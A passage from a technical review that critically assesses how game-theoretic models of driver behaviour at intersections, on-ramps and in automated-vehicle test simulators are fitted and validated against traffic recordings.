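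With the hand-set weights described earlier, failing to wait for a pedestrian lowers the payoff by 1 point, while safety and progress together can change it by at most 0.75. A driver who cuts in front of a pedestrian with right of way therefore gets a payoff at least 0.25 lower than a driver who waits, however much time the manoeuvre saves. Under any of these theories, cutting in is a large mistake.

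### Measuring mistakes in payoff

Researchers usually estimate the precision parameter λ from the probability that the logit formula gives each observed action. Because the available actions change from one game to the next, Sarkar uses payoff shortfalls instead. A shortfall is the payoff of the action the theory predicts minus the payoff of the action the driver took.

The method assumes that shortfalls follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. If three drivers fall short by 0, 0.05 and 0.25, the mean is 0.1, so λ is 10. A regression then lets λ vary with five features of the situation: the part of the intersection, the next change of the traffic light, the driver's speed, whether pedestrians are present and the number of other relevant vehicles. For the level-1 mixture, a further step estimates the share of level-0 drivers.

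The score for each decision is the logarithm of

λ · exp(−λ · shortfall)

The shortfall method uses a density, which can exceed 1 and is not the probability of an action. With λ = 10, a driver who takes the predicted action scores ln 10 whether there was one alternative or nine. By contrast, if every alternative is worth 0.05 less than the best action, the logit formula with the same λ gives the best action a probability of 0.62 when there is one alternative and 0.15 when there are nine.

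A worse problem is that a theory that squeezes the payoffs together looks better than it is. If a modeller halves every payoff in the game, no driver's best action changes, but every shortfall halves, the fitted λ doubles, and the log-likelihood rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, per decision. Over 12,526 decisions, that is a gain of nearly 8,700 for a model that predicts exactly the same behaviour.

Using maxmax on the lower level may cause this squeezing as a side effect. Maxmax values each manoeuvre by its best possible outcome, and most manoeuvres have some outcome in which no one comes close to anyone else. In all six comparisons in the thesis, maxmax gave a higher λ than maxmin, by 3.9 to 6.3. Sarkar takes this as a reason to prefer maxmax, but it could equally be an effect of the payoff scale. Comparisons between families that treat trajectories in the same way are less affected, because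 their payoffs come from much the same table.

The method also favours Nash equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, Sarkar measures the shortfall from the one closest to what the driver did. In the merging game of the first section, going fits one pure equilibrium and waiting fits the other. The shortfall would therefore be zero whatever the merging driver did, even though the theory had not predicted the driver's choice.

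### From Nash to drivers who expect rule-following

In the published study, Nash equilibrium with quantal errors, combined with bounds sampling, fit the data best. The same theory with a single trajectory per manoeuvre predicted held-out games worst. A theory of how drivers reason should not go from worst to best because the modeller added eight trajectories. At the very least, the study did not separate the merits of Nash reasoning from those of the trajectories.

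Sarkar's thesis reaches a different conclusion from recordings of the same intersection. The rule-expecting drivers of the fourth family do best. They assume that everyone else will obey the traffic rules, work out the best response to that, and make errors in carrying it out. On average, all five rule-expecting models had smaller shortfalls than the other 25. The two that used bounds sampling had Akaike information criteria of about −225 and −196, where lower is better, and no other model got below −158. (The values are negative because a density can exceed 1.)

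Adding a stronger rival does not fully explain the change. The best Nash model in the thesis ranked tenth of thirty by average shortfall, even though the method allowed its equilibrium to be chosen after the fact. It placed behind the five new models and four from the level-0 and level-1 families, which had been in the original comparison. The thesis also concludes that modellers lose little by using a single typical trajectory, which is hard to reconcile with the published study, where the Nash model that used one came last. The evidence for Nash play at this intersection is therefore weak, and the first author's later work does not support the 2021 abstract's finding.

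The new family is psychologically plausible, because assuming that the oncoming driver will follow the rules is much easier than solving for an equilibrium. But it is barely a game, because each driver reacts to a forecast of the other drivers based on the traffic rules. That forecast is the same whether the other drivers want to save time or dislike braking.

### Red lights are easy to predict

Sarkar found that λ varied much more between situations than between models. The table gives the average λ for the rule-expecting and Nash models, both with maxmax and bounds sampling.

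| Situation | Rule-expecting | Nash with quantal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Light will turn green within 10 seconds | 103 | 28 |
| Light will turn green later than that | 77 | 22 |
| Light will turn amber or red within 10 seconds | 25 | 11 |
| Light will turn amber or red later than that | 15 | 8 |
| Driver is carrying out a left turn | 15 | 11 |
| Driver is moving at high speed | 9 | 7 |

In the first two rows the light is red, so a left-turning driver can only wait. Both models predict this well, and the rule-expecting model predicts it extremely well, as a model built on traffic rules should. The gap between the models is far smaller when a driver is turning left across traffic, where the λ of 15 corresponds to a typical shortfall of about 0.065 and the λ of 11 to about 0.09.

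A good part of the new family's lead therefore comes from situations with little strategic interaction between drivers. The overall ranking mostly reflects how well the models predict ordinary traffic at a signalled intersection. The fifth row is more relevant to how drivers negotiate a left turn, but it provides less evidence for any one theory.

The accuracy figures have the same weakness. For this comparison, Sarkar had each of the five models with a single trajectory predict one manoeuvre. The rule-expecting model was right 75% of the time on average, while a rule-based model, whose drivers follow the traffic rules, was right 78% of the time. The rule-based model was better at predicting waits for oncoming vehicles and pedestrians, and the games were better at predicting whether a driver would follow the car ahead into the intersection. Sarkar attributes the result to the many recorded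 moments that involve no strategic reasoning, such as the approach to the intersection. That is fair, but it also means that these data cannot show that the game adds anything to the rules.

### Thirty random splits

To test prediction, Sarkar estimated each model on a random 75% of the games, scored it on the other 25%, and repeated this thirty times. Sarkar describes only random subsampling and mentions no step to keep one vehicle's successive decisions on the same side of the split.

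Games should be split by vehicle because one waiting driver supplies a run of nearly identical decisions. If 75% of games are instead assigned to training at random, a test game in the middle of a driver's sequence has a 94% chance (1 − 0.25²) of having at least one adjacent game in the training set. The model is then tested mostly on drivers who also appear in its training data.

These models have too few parameters to memorise individual drivers, so the leak probably does not inflate their scores by much. Its main effect is to make the scores look more certain than they are. Scores from thirty splits of the same games lie close together, but this narrow spread is little guide to how the models would do with new drivers. Grouping by vehicle would not have been enough to show that the ranking holds elsewhere, because every game comes from one intersection with its own signal timings and local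 habits. A stricter test would fit λ in Waterloo and predict turns in another city.

### Drivers who change their minds

Modelling every second as a separate game makes it hard to explain a driver who waits for three cars and then squeezes in front of the fourth. Sarkar and colleagues connect the decisions in their work on dynamic cognitive hierarchies. Each game lasts 6 seconds, with a decision every 2 seconds, and the players can learn from what has happened so far. This study also used two datasets, the Waterloo recordings and inD from Germany. The researchers extracted 1,678 games, each between a turning car and an oncoming one, from data on about 10,000 vehicles.

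Drivers at the bottom of this hierarchy follow the accommodating or the non-accommodating rule described earlier, and leave their preferred manoeuvre only if no way of doing it is safe enough. The level of safety they require depends on their type, a number from −1 to 1 on the same scale as the safety payoff. The researchers allow five types: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

A level-1 driver watches the other car to narrow down its driver's type. If an accommodating driver proceeds even though the safest way of waiting scored 0.4, that driver's threshold must be above 0.4, which leaves only types 0.5 and 1. The level-1 driver then picks the best response to what the remaining types might do. The researchers stopped at level 1, partly because higher levels had added little in other fields.

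They also tested two equilibrium models. Both relax the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a plan that remains an equilibrium at every later decision. The safety-satisfied version also accepts any action that is as safe as the equilibrium action or that meets the driver's own safety threshold. The manoeuvre-satisfied version accepts any trajectory within the equilibrium manoeuvre that beats every alternative manoeuvre. The researchers designed the last model, called "robust", for automated vehicles. It plans for the worst case among the types of driver that the other driver might still be.

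The models without strategic reasoning were compared with maxmax, and the strategic models with quantal level-k at λ = 1 and 0.5. The table shows the share of games in which each model could reproduce what the driver did.

| Model | Waterloo, left turns | Waterloo, right turns | inD, left turns | inD, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmax (rival) | 33% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Accommodating | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
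| Non-accommodating | 18% | 9% | 8% | 18% |
| Quantal level-k, λ = 1 (rival) | 18% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Quantal level-k, λ = 0.5 (rival) | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Level-1 | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Safety-satisfied equilibrium | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |
| Manoeuvre-satisfied equilibrium | 30% | 45% | 22% | 27% |
| Robust | 56% | 67% | 52% | 53% |

These are match rates rather than prediction rates. A game counts as a match if at least one combination of driver types makes the model produce the observed behaviour. With five types for each of two drivers, a model has up to 25 chances to match each game, and the researchers held no games back for testing. The rates therefore show how often a model could have produced the observed behaviour if each driver's type had been known beforehand.

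The safety-satisfied equilibrium shows how large this freedom can be. Its matches came from drivers with an average type between −0.84 and −0.94, who hardly care about safety. A threshold that low permits almost any action, so a match gives almost no evidence about whether drivers play near an equilibrium. Sarkar and colleagues recognise the problem and prefer the level-1 model, whose matched types are mostly moderate, on the assumption that the average driver is moderate too. They did not estimate how types are distributed in the population. With a distribution fitted to some drivers, the model could predict the probabilities of other drivers' actions instead of only matching observed ones.

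In every column, the match rates of the two starting rules add up to exactly 100%. Sarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that the pair captures all the driving in the data, but the rules may simply sort drivers into those who gave way and those who did not, since one favours waiting and the other favours proceeding. The accommodating rule would then match 82% to 92% of games because that many turning drivers yield to oncoming traffic, as the law requires. The researchers say its performance is not very surprising for this reason. They also leave open when and why a driver switches from one rule to the other, so they describe the starting model as partly descriptive.

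It is still awkward for the strategic models that the accommodating rule matched more games than any of them in all four columns.

The quantal level-k models were also handicapped because their values of λ came from an earlier study by Tian and colleagues. Reusing those values is safe only if both studies scale payoffs the same way. Payoffs here run from −1 to 1, so at λ = 0.5 a driver choosing between the best and worst possible outcomes would pick the worst 27% of the time. Fitting λ to these games might have closed some of the gap of 10 to 22 percentage points between the better quantal level-k model and the level-1 model. This was not tested, though it would have taken little computation.

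The left turns in Waterloo were harder to match than the right turns, partly because impatient drivers crept forward while they waited, which is the labelling problem from the earlier left-turn example. The difference was smaller in the German data, where the game begins with the turning car still behind the stop line and creeping gains the driver less.

The researchers also ran the models in three simulated situations based on common American crash types: clearing an intersection as the light turns yellow, merging into a turn lane just before an intersection, and pulling out of a parking space. A model succeeded if it produced the outcome the researchers expected, such as the parked car waiting for the approaching one to pass. The level-1 and robust models succeeded more often than the equilibrium models and quantal level-k. This result is useful for designing automated cars, but it isn't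 evidence about human drivers, because they don't always do what an observer would expect.

### Left turns with quantal response equilibrium

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) models the turning driver and the oncoming driver as a two-player game. It solves the game with quantal response equilibrium, which gives a probability for each choice, and compares the result with Nash equilibrium, which omits the noise in drivers' choices. This is a sensible test of the noise, because the two models differ only in how precisely drivers choose. It does not test whether a game is necessary, which would require a comparison with a model whose drivers do not reason about each other.

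The study is also small, since calibration leaves only about 246 of its 819 conflict frames for testing. If a model predicts the right action in 80% of 246 independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points. But frames from the same encounter are not independent. If each encounter supplied ten frames and the model predicted all ten correctly or all ten incorrectly, there would be only about 25 independent cases, and the margin would grow to about 16 points. With so few cases, only a very large advantage over Nash would show up reliably.

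The noise in the model gives every action a nonzero probability, a benefit that does not require a large sample. The model is therefore almost guaranteed a better log-likelihood than a pure Nash equilibrium, so the useful comparison would be with Nash plus trembles or quantal errors.

### Merging games and their prediction rates

Sarkar's thesis does not settle whether findings from intersections carry over to motorways. Lanes fix where two paths cross at an intersection, but drivers at an on-ramp choose where their paths meet as they go, and a merging driver who finds one gap closed can try for the next.

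Kita fitted a merging game to video of a Japanese motorway. Sarkar notes that Kita solved the game for a mixed equilibrium and chose the payoffs by maximum likelihood, taking the values that make the observed merges most probable. This method suits a model that gives probabilities. But in a mixed equilibrium, the merging drivers' probabilities depend only on the through drivers' payoffs. If merging cars in the video go more often near the end of the ramp, the model can therefore explain this only by a change in the through drivers' payoffs along the ramp, not by the merging drivers' growing urgency. Such a model could predict merges well and still explain them wrongly, and the error would matter once someone lengthened the ramp in a simulator.

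Kang and Rakha's repeated game, calibrated on NGSIM merges, has the clearest prediction rate, about 86% correct. It was more accurate than their previous merging game, and in simulation it reproduced real merging better than a one-shot version. Both comparisons were with closely related games, so they support the updated payoffs and the memory of earlier rounds but do not show how a plain gap-acceptance rule would have scored on the same merges.

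The 86% for Kang and Rakha's model does not show that it is better than the Waterloo models that scored 75%. Their merging driver has three options and the through driver has two, while the Waterloo models had to predict one of nine manoeuvres. The Waterloo figure also includes drivers waiting at red lights, while the merging figure includes only drivers who were about to merge.

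## Level-k driver models built for vehicle-testing simulators

Most of the games in the previous section involve a few drivers at one junction or ramp. A simulator for testing automated vehicles needs dozens of cars that keep making decisions for minutes, and solving a game among all of them at every step would take too long. Yildiray Yildiz of Bilkent University in Ankara and Nan Li, Ilya Kolmanovsky, Anouck Girard and colleagues at the University of Michigan avoided this by computing the drivers' behaviour in advance. They combined level-k reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) used this method to simulate up to 30 cars on a three-lane motorway. They compared two automated-driving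 controllers in this traffic and tuned one of them.

### Training one level at a time

Albaba and Yildiz extended the method to five lanes in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*. Each modelled driver sees up to nine nearby cars. In the simpler version, the driver knows only whether each car is close (under 11 m), far (over 27 m) or in between, and whether it is approaching, moving away or neither. The driver can hold speed, accelerate, brake, accelerate hard, brake hard, move left or move right.

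The researchers wrote the level-0 rule by hand. It depends only on the car ahead, and a level-0 driver never changes lane:

- Brake hard if the car ahead is close and approaching.
- Brake if it is close and keeping its distance, or at a middle distance and approaching.
- Accelerate if it is far away, or at a middle distance and moving away.
- Otherwise hold speed.

To make a level-1 driver, the researchers train one car on a 600 m ring road with 125 level-0 cars, spaced about 24 m apart in each lane. The car gains reward for speed and loses it for crashing, for getting close to the car ahead and for effort, with lane changes counting as the most effort. Training takes about 20 hours on one computer. The researchers then fill the ring with copies of the level-1 driver, train a new car among them to make a level-2 driver, and repeat the process for level-3. Because only one car learns at a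 time, the method can handle far more players than a Stackelberg game can.

Unlike most driver games, this one gives each action a probability. A neural network estimates Q(a), the total reward the driver can expect after taking action a, with later rewards counting for less. The logit formula turns these estimates into probabilities, with Q(a) as the payoff and λ = 1/T. The "temperature" T starts at 50, so that the car tries every action, and falls to 1 during training. If Q is 2 higher for one of two actions, the driver takes that action 51% of the time at T = 50 and 88% of the time at T = 1. Because the training schedule sets the final T and the researchers chose the reward weights, no traffic data determine how strongly these drivers favor the action with the higher Q.

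A simulator also needs drivers of different levels. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Tian, Li and colleagues simulate a road network with 15 level-1 and 15 level-2 cars. They chose these levels because laboratory experiments suggest that most people reason one or two steps ahead, but they did not estimate the proportions from traffic data. The more recent driver model *CHARMS* (2025) still builds its higher levels from a preset level-0 rule.

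### Comparing the policies with individual drivers

Albaba and Yildiz compared their simulated drivers with NGSIM recordings of 2,168 people on US-101 in Los Angeles and 1,835 on I-80 near San Francisco. They grouped each person's recorded moments by state, the combination of surroundings the driver faced. For each state a driver had been in at least three times, they calculated how often the driver took each action. They then compared these frequencies with the model's probabilities, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test described earlier.

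Each driver's score is the share of tested states that pass, and the table gives the average over all drivers. The often-quoted 77% is the average share of states that pass, not the share of drivers. The model was compared only with a uniform policy, which gives all seven actions the same probability. The uniform policy's scores here were calculated by subtracting the reported differences from the model's scores.

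| Recording | Minimum visits to a state | Level-k, grouped distances and speeds | Level-k, exact distances and speeds | Uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-101 | 3 | 40.2% | 76.7% | 34.0% |
| US-101 | 5 | 34.8% | 72.7% | 20.5% |
| I-80 | 3 | 46.4% | 71.5% | 14.9% |
| I-80 | 5 | 41.9% | 64.5% | 6.3% |

With exact distances and speeds, the level-k drivers do far better than the uniform policy. When distances and speeds are grouped, their lead on US-101 is only 6 points if the minimum is three visits. Noise in the recordings may partly explain the smaller lead. The grouping treats another car as approaching if the gap closes faster than 0.1 m/s, but NGSIM speeds cluster around values about 0.7 m/s apart. Albaba and Yildiz replaced impossible jumps in speed, but this would not make the remaining speeds accurate to 0.1 m/s.

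If visits were independent, a correct model would pass in at least 95% of states, whatever minimum number of visits the analyst required. Even the better level-k version falls well short of that, and every score in the table drops when the minimum rises from three visits to five. Albaba and Yildiz correctly point out that their model's lead over the uniform policy grows at the same time, because more data make the test better at detecting wrong models. But with more data, the test also detects more errors in their own model.

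The researchers say they chose this rival because a comparison needs another model that gives probabilities over the same seven actions. At least two obvious alternatives were available. They could have tested the level-0 rule, since it uses the same actions and they already replaced any probability below 1% with 1%. They could also have counted how often US-101 drivers took each action and used those frequencies to predict drivers on I-80. Beating either would have been much better evidence for the game-theoretic model than beating a driver who brakes hard or changes lane at random.

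### What a passed test leaves open

As the earlier scoring example showed, a model can pass this test simply because there are too few observations, and three visits to a state are very few.

In *Stochastic Driver Modeling and Validation with Traffic Data* (2019), Albaba, Yildiz and colleagues ran an earlier version of this test. They acknowledged that the uniform policy, which they called the "dumb policy", still passed in a reasonable share of states because drivers had visited most states too few times for the test to reject it. The same explanation applies to the states where their own model passed. Albaba and Yildiz likewise state that failing to reject a model means there is not enough evidence against it.

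Successive actions are also correlated, which can make the test too strict. NGSIM records ten frames a second. Suppose drivers in some state hold speed 60% of the time and accelerate 40%, and each driver sticks with one choice for a second. If every frame counts as a visit, each driver supplies ten identical actions, and the test can reject a model that has the percentages right. Too few visits raise the pass rate and correlated visits lower it, so it is hard to say what the 73% pass rate would have been with independent data.

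The states a driver visits repeatedly are also likely to be uneventful. A state describes up to nine surrounding cars, so it changes whenever one of them crosses a boundary between groups. A driver covers the roughly 500 m of filmed road on I-80 in about a minute. A contested lane change may pass through several states once each and never enter the test, which includes only states visited at least three times.

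Another weakness of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance here is that it adds up probabilities in order, although the seven actions have no natural order. Suppose a driver holds speed on all three visits, and a model predicts that drivers accelerate half the time, brake half the time and almost never hold speed. If the actions are listed as accelerate, hold, brake, the distance is about 0.5 and the model passes, even though it gave the driver's only observed action almost no probability. If holding speed is listed first, the distance is about 1 and the test rejects the model.

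### Choosing the level after seeing the data

With only three or four levels, a model may have no level that suits a particular driver. Yaldiz and Yildiz (2022), in *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes*, allow any level between 0 and 3. In their example, a level-0 driver turns right with probability 0.8, a level-1 driver with probability 0.15 and a real driver with probability 0.4. A straight line between the two levels would put the real driver at about level 0.6. Yaldiz and Yildiz use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth curve through known points. When the curve gives an action a negative probability, they shift and rescale the values.

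This version passed in 80.3% of states on US-101 with grouped distances and speeds, compared with 34.8% for whole-number levels. But the researchers searched for the level that did best on the test, running four searches of up to 50 steps each for every state of every driver. A driver can be level 0.3 in one state and level 1.4 in the next. The 80.3% shows how often some level between 0 and 3 is compatible with what a driver did, which is a much easier standard than predicting it. Yaldiz and Yildiz say that the improvement is not surprising given the infinite number of policies, and that they present one of the comparisons to show the model's flexibility.

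The whole-number models may have had a smaller advantage of the same kind. Albaba and Yildiz report a single combined score for their level-k drivers. If a state passed whenever any level fitted, the level-k models had several chances to pass in each state, compared with one for the uniform policy.

Yaldiz and Yildiz also conclude that drivers, like players in laboratory games, rarely reason several steps ahead, because most of the levels they found were below 1.75, with the largest group between 1.1 and 1.5. But they left out the states in which no level passed, and each state had so few visits that several quite different levels may pass equally well. The pattern is only suggestive without a range of uncertainty for each level.

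Their theoretical result gives little support to the in-between levels either. They prove that the best response to a mixture of levels is the level just above the mixture's most common member. The proof assumes a payoff of 1 for being exactly one level above the opponent and 0 otherwise, so it does not use the speed and safety rewards that the drivers learned from. A later journal paper, *Driver modeling using a continuous policy space* (2023), presents the Gaussian-process method.

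Köprülü and Yıldız (2021), in *Act to Reason*, let the level change for a different reason. Their drivers first learn the ordinary levels, then learn in a second round of training to choose a level for the next moment. This lets a merging driver adapt when the traffic is more aggressive than expected. Köprülü and Yıldız used I-80 data to set the road layout and the range of starting speeds, and evaluated the drivers in simulation. They cite the earlier tests by Albaba and Yildiz as evidence that level-k drivers resemble real ones.

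### Replaying a few filmed scenes

Another way to check a model is to start a simulation from the first frame of a recording, let the model drive every vehicle, and see whether the result matches the recording. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, did this with two scenes from Canmore, Alberta, one with three vehicles and one with four. They called the accuracy "satisfactory" based on pictures of the simulated and recorded traffic, and gave no error in metres or seconds.

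Their model is a leader–follower game rather than a level-k one, and it assigns the leader by right of way. The car closer to the intersection leads. If two cars are equally close, the one on the right leads, and if that does not settle it, a car going straight leads one that is turning. When drivers take turns as the law expects, a "first come, first served" rule would probably reproduce the order too. The intersection also had traffic lights, although the model is for intersections without them, so the researchers included only vehicles that were allowed to enter.

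Tian and colleagues used level-k drivers to replay two scenes from a T-junction in the INTERACTION data, one with two vehicles and one with three. The simulated scenes look much like the recorded ones. In both, one car is level-2 and the rest are level-1. The outcome depends heavily on this choice, because their level-0 driver treats all other cars as stationary obstacles and pushes ahead, which makes level-1 drivers cautious and level-2 drivers aggressive. Two cars and two levels give only four combinations, so anyone who has watched the recording can pick the one in which the correct car goes first. A more demanding test would set the levels using only the first second of the recording and predict the rest.

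Tian and colleagues also compared average speeds in 56 recorded scenes with those in 2,000 simulated ones. The simulated cars were slower, partly because the model limits them to 5 m/s (18 km/h). They note that the 95% confidence intervals for the simulations lie inside those for the recordings. The intervals for the recordings are wide because there are only 56 scenes, which means many other models would also pass this check.

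To make the simulation fast, they trained a neural network to copy the decisions that the level-k calculation produces. The 97.8% accuracy reported in their paper is how often the network agreed with that calculation, not with human drivers. Unlike the motorway policies, the network returns a single action, so any variety in the simulated traffic comes from the mixture of levels and the starting positions.

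### Crash counts and the 100-Car study

Yoo and Langari's *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* uses crashes as the point of comparison. Its Stackelberg game includes an aggressiveness setting from 0 to 1 that also represents inattention. More aggressive drivers look less far ahead when judging whether a gap is safe and are slower to notice another car moving into their lane.

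Yoo and Langari simulated a 200 m stretch of three-lane motorway with six vehicles at a time. They compared the results with the 100-Car study, which recorded 82 crashes and 761 near-crashes among American drivers over more than a year and about 2 million miles. In the simulation, attentive drivers had 1 crash and 12 near-crashes, and inattentive drivers, with aggressiveness set to 0.75, had 2 crashes and 26 near-crashes. The model overestimated crash rates by a similar amount in each category, and they see this consistency as encouraging.

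Three crashes are too few to support any conclusion about inattention, because any split of three gives one group at least twice as many as the other. The near-crash counts are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them, but the model's aggressive drivers accept smaller safety margins by design. Simulating them should therefore produce more near-crashes whether or not real drivers play a Stackelberg game. The researchers also defined crashes and near-crashes by thresholds on a measure of the distance between vehicles, and the absolute rates depend on those thresholds.

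Yoo and Langari accept most of this. They describe the comparison as qualitative, not a "true quantitative validation". They conclude that the model needs better validation and propose using driving simulators and test tracks.

### Tests on drivers the models have not seen

Albaba and Yildiz argue that overfitting is not a concern for their model, because they trained it on simulated traffic and used the US-101 data only to set the distance groups and the range of accelerations. They added a test on the I-80 recordings because these had played no part in building the model. Their argument is good for the trained policies, but it is weaker if the analysis picks the best of several levels for each state, because the level is then fitted to the driver being tested.

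It also leaves simulator users without a way to choose the mixture of levels. One could estimate the mixture on US-101 and score its predictions for I-80 drivers by log-likelihood, or estimate each driver's level from the first half of a recording and predict the second half. Yaldiz and Yildiz (2022) did neither, since they chose levels and scored them on the same actions. In April 2026, Rahmani and colleagues still described calibrating the distribution of reasoning levels from naturalistic data as a possible way to make simulated traffic more realistic.

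## Fitting continuous games to whole trajectories

A simulator has to move its cars as well as choose their manoeuvres. A differential game, in which drivers choose continuous motion, calculates the order in which the cars pass and the paths they take together. Modellers usually describe each driver by a cost, which is a payoff with the sign reversed. The cost adds up penalties over time for things like driving slower than desired, braking hard and coming close to another car, each multiplied by a weight. Researchers can't observe the weights, so they infer them from recorded trajectories.

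### One problem inside another

Suppose a merging car will reach the end of its ramp in 5 seconds, just ahead of a through car. At their current speeds, the gap between them will be 20 m shorter than both drivers would like. The merging driver can speed up by a m/s and the through driver can slow down by b m/s, which leaves a shortfall of

r = 20 − 5(a + b)

The merging driver's cost is a² + w₁r² and the through driver's is b² + w₂r². Both drivers dislike changing speed and having a short gap, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much the gap matters to each.

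For given weights, the game is easy to solve. The merging driver's cost is lowest at a = 5w₁r, and the through driver's at b = 5w₂r. If both weights are 0.04, then a and b both equal 0.2r, so r = 20 − 2r. The shortfall r is therefore 6.7 m, and each driver changes speed by 1.33 m/s.

Now suppose a recording shows the merging driver speeding up by 2 m/s and the through driver slowing by 1 m/s. The shortfall is 5 m, so w₁ = 2/25 = 0.08 and w₂ = 1/25 = 0.04. Researchers call this an inverse game because it infers the weights from the drivers' behaviour.

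Algebra alone can't find the weights for real traffic. In a realistic model, each driver chooses steering and acceleration ten times a second, recordings contain errors, and usually no weights reproduce the recording exactly. Researchers therefore use the same nested method as the 2007 merging game, in which an inner step solves the game for trial weights and an outer step adjusts the weights to fit the recording.

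The inner problem can require a lot of computation, so some methods avoid solving it again for every trial set of weights. At an equilibrium, no driver can reduce their cost by slightly changing their own plan, which gives a set of equations. Older methods insert the recorded motion into these equations and choose the weights that come closest to satisfying them. These methods need accurate accelerations, but acceleration is usually the least accurate quantity in a traffic recording. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the true motion and the weights together, and requires the estimated motion to be an equilibrium.

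They compared the two approaches on 880 noisy simulated encounters between two vehicles. When the data left out the vehicles' speeds, the older method produced weights that made the game unsolvable in 218 cases, while the joint method never did. But the simulated vehicles were playing the game, with costs of the form that the method assumed. The test therefore shows that the method can recover the weights of such players, but not that human drivers play the game this way.

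### Weights that a recording cannot determine

Doubling every weight in a driver's cost doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost, so a recording can determine only the ratios between weights. The merging example avoided this problem by setting the weight on changing speed to 1. In one of their examples, Peters and colleagues make the weights add up to 1. They also keep the weights above zero, because if all of them were zero, every trajectory would have the same cost and the model would fit any recording.

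Other ambiguities are harder to remove. In *Learning Game-Theoretic Models of Multiagent Trajectories Using Implicit Layers*, Geiger and Straehle (2020) analyse two pedestrians who walk at constant speeds along crossing paths. Each has a desired speed and a weight on keeping to it, so there are four unknowns but only two recorded speeds. Someone walking at 1.2 m/s might want to walk at 1.5 m/s and be willing to compromise, or want to walk at 1.25 m/s and hardly compromise. Geiger and Straehle prove that the modeller can determine the desired speeds from the data if the weights are fixed in advance.

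Control theorists have described all the costs that produce a given Nash equilibrium in games with linear motion and quadratic costs, like the merging example. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) covers weights that can change over time, and *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) covers games without a fixed end. The 2026 paper also points out a second problem. A single set of weights may have several equilibria, and a solver may not find the recorded one. Weights that fit an encounter perfectly could therefore predict a different outcome when someone solves the game again.

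### Game solvers inside neural networks

The methods above estimate weights from an encounter that has already happened, but forecasting requires the weights beforehand. Geiger and Straehle train a neural network to estimate them from the drivers' past motion, then pass them to a layer that solves the game and returns the predicted trajectories.

Training requires knowing how the solution changes with the weights, and calculus gives this without solving the game again. In the merging example with equal weights w, each driver changes speed by 100w/(1 + 50w). At w = 0.04, this is 1.33 m/s, and raising w by 0.01 adds about 0.1 m/s. If the recorded change was 1.43 m/s, training pushes the network towards a weight of 0.05.

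To keep the game solvable, Geiger and Straehle use a potential game, in which minimising a single function gives an equilibrium. In the merging example with equal weights, that function is a² + b² + wr². This form requires both drivers to care equally about the gap between them. The requirement is less restrictive than it sounds because the scale of a cost doesn't matter, so dividing each driver's cost by that driver's own weight on the gap makes the two gap terms equal. The drivers then differ only in how much they dislike changing speed. Diehl, Klosek and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control*, similarly represent assertive drivers by raising their other weights, such as the weight on reaching a goal.

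A merge can have one equilibrium for each passing order. Geiger and Straehle divide the possible trajectories by which car goes first and when the merge happens, find the equilibrium in each part, and use another network to give each a probability. Theirs is one of the few continuous games that give a probability that the merging car goes first.

The evidence for Geiger and Straehle's model is thin. They tested it on highD and on their own drone recordings, but only 25 and 23 merges were left after they excluded scenes in which other cars might interfere. Over 7 seconds, the average error was 3.6 m on highD and 3.7 m on the new data. The better of two ordinary neural networks had errors of 5.0 m and 3.6 m. A version of their model with more built-in knowledge about speeds did better than both networks, with errors of 2.9 m and 3.2 m. Each model had fewer than 20 merges to learn from, and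 built-in assumptions help most when data is scarce. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that the small datasets limit the significance of the results. They scored only the most likely trajectory, so they did not test the model's probabilities.

Diehl and colleagues add a similar layer to several existing networks and report better predictions on two large real driving datasets. Comparing the same network with and without the layer shows the layer's effect more clearly than comparing unrelated models. Diehl and colleagues also say that earlier inverse-game methods had been tested mainly in simulation.

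### Selfish and generous drivers

One early model summarised each driver's attitude to others in a single number. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed social value orientation from psychology, where it measures how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. They express it as an angle φ:

utility = cos(φ) · (own reward) + sin(φ) · (other driver's reward)

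A driver with φ = 0 is egoistic, one at 45° values both drivers' rewards equally, and one at 90° is purely altruistic. Negative angles describe competitive drivers, who gain from the other's loss. If letting someone merge lowers the through driver's reward by 1 and raises the merging driver's by 3, yielding is worth 3 sin(φ) − cos(φ) to the through driver, which is positive for any angle above about 18°.

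Schwarting and colleagues learned the rewards from NGSIM data. They estimated each driver's angle from the car's motion as the merge unfolded, then solved for a Nash equilibrium to predict what would happen next. They tested this on 92 merges against a baseline model in which each driver treats the other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Model | Mean squared position error, relative to the baseline |
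|---|---|
| Non-interactive baseline | 1.000 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each driver | 0.821 |
| Game with a continually updated angle | 0.753 |

The often-quoted 25% improvement, in the last row, is a reduction in squared error. The square root of 0.753 is 0.87, so the typical error in metres fell by about 13%. The game alone cut squared error by only 5%. The rest came from letting the model adapt to each driver, and the baseline had no comparable setting to adjust. A non-interactive model might also have reduced its error if its desired speed had been continually updated.

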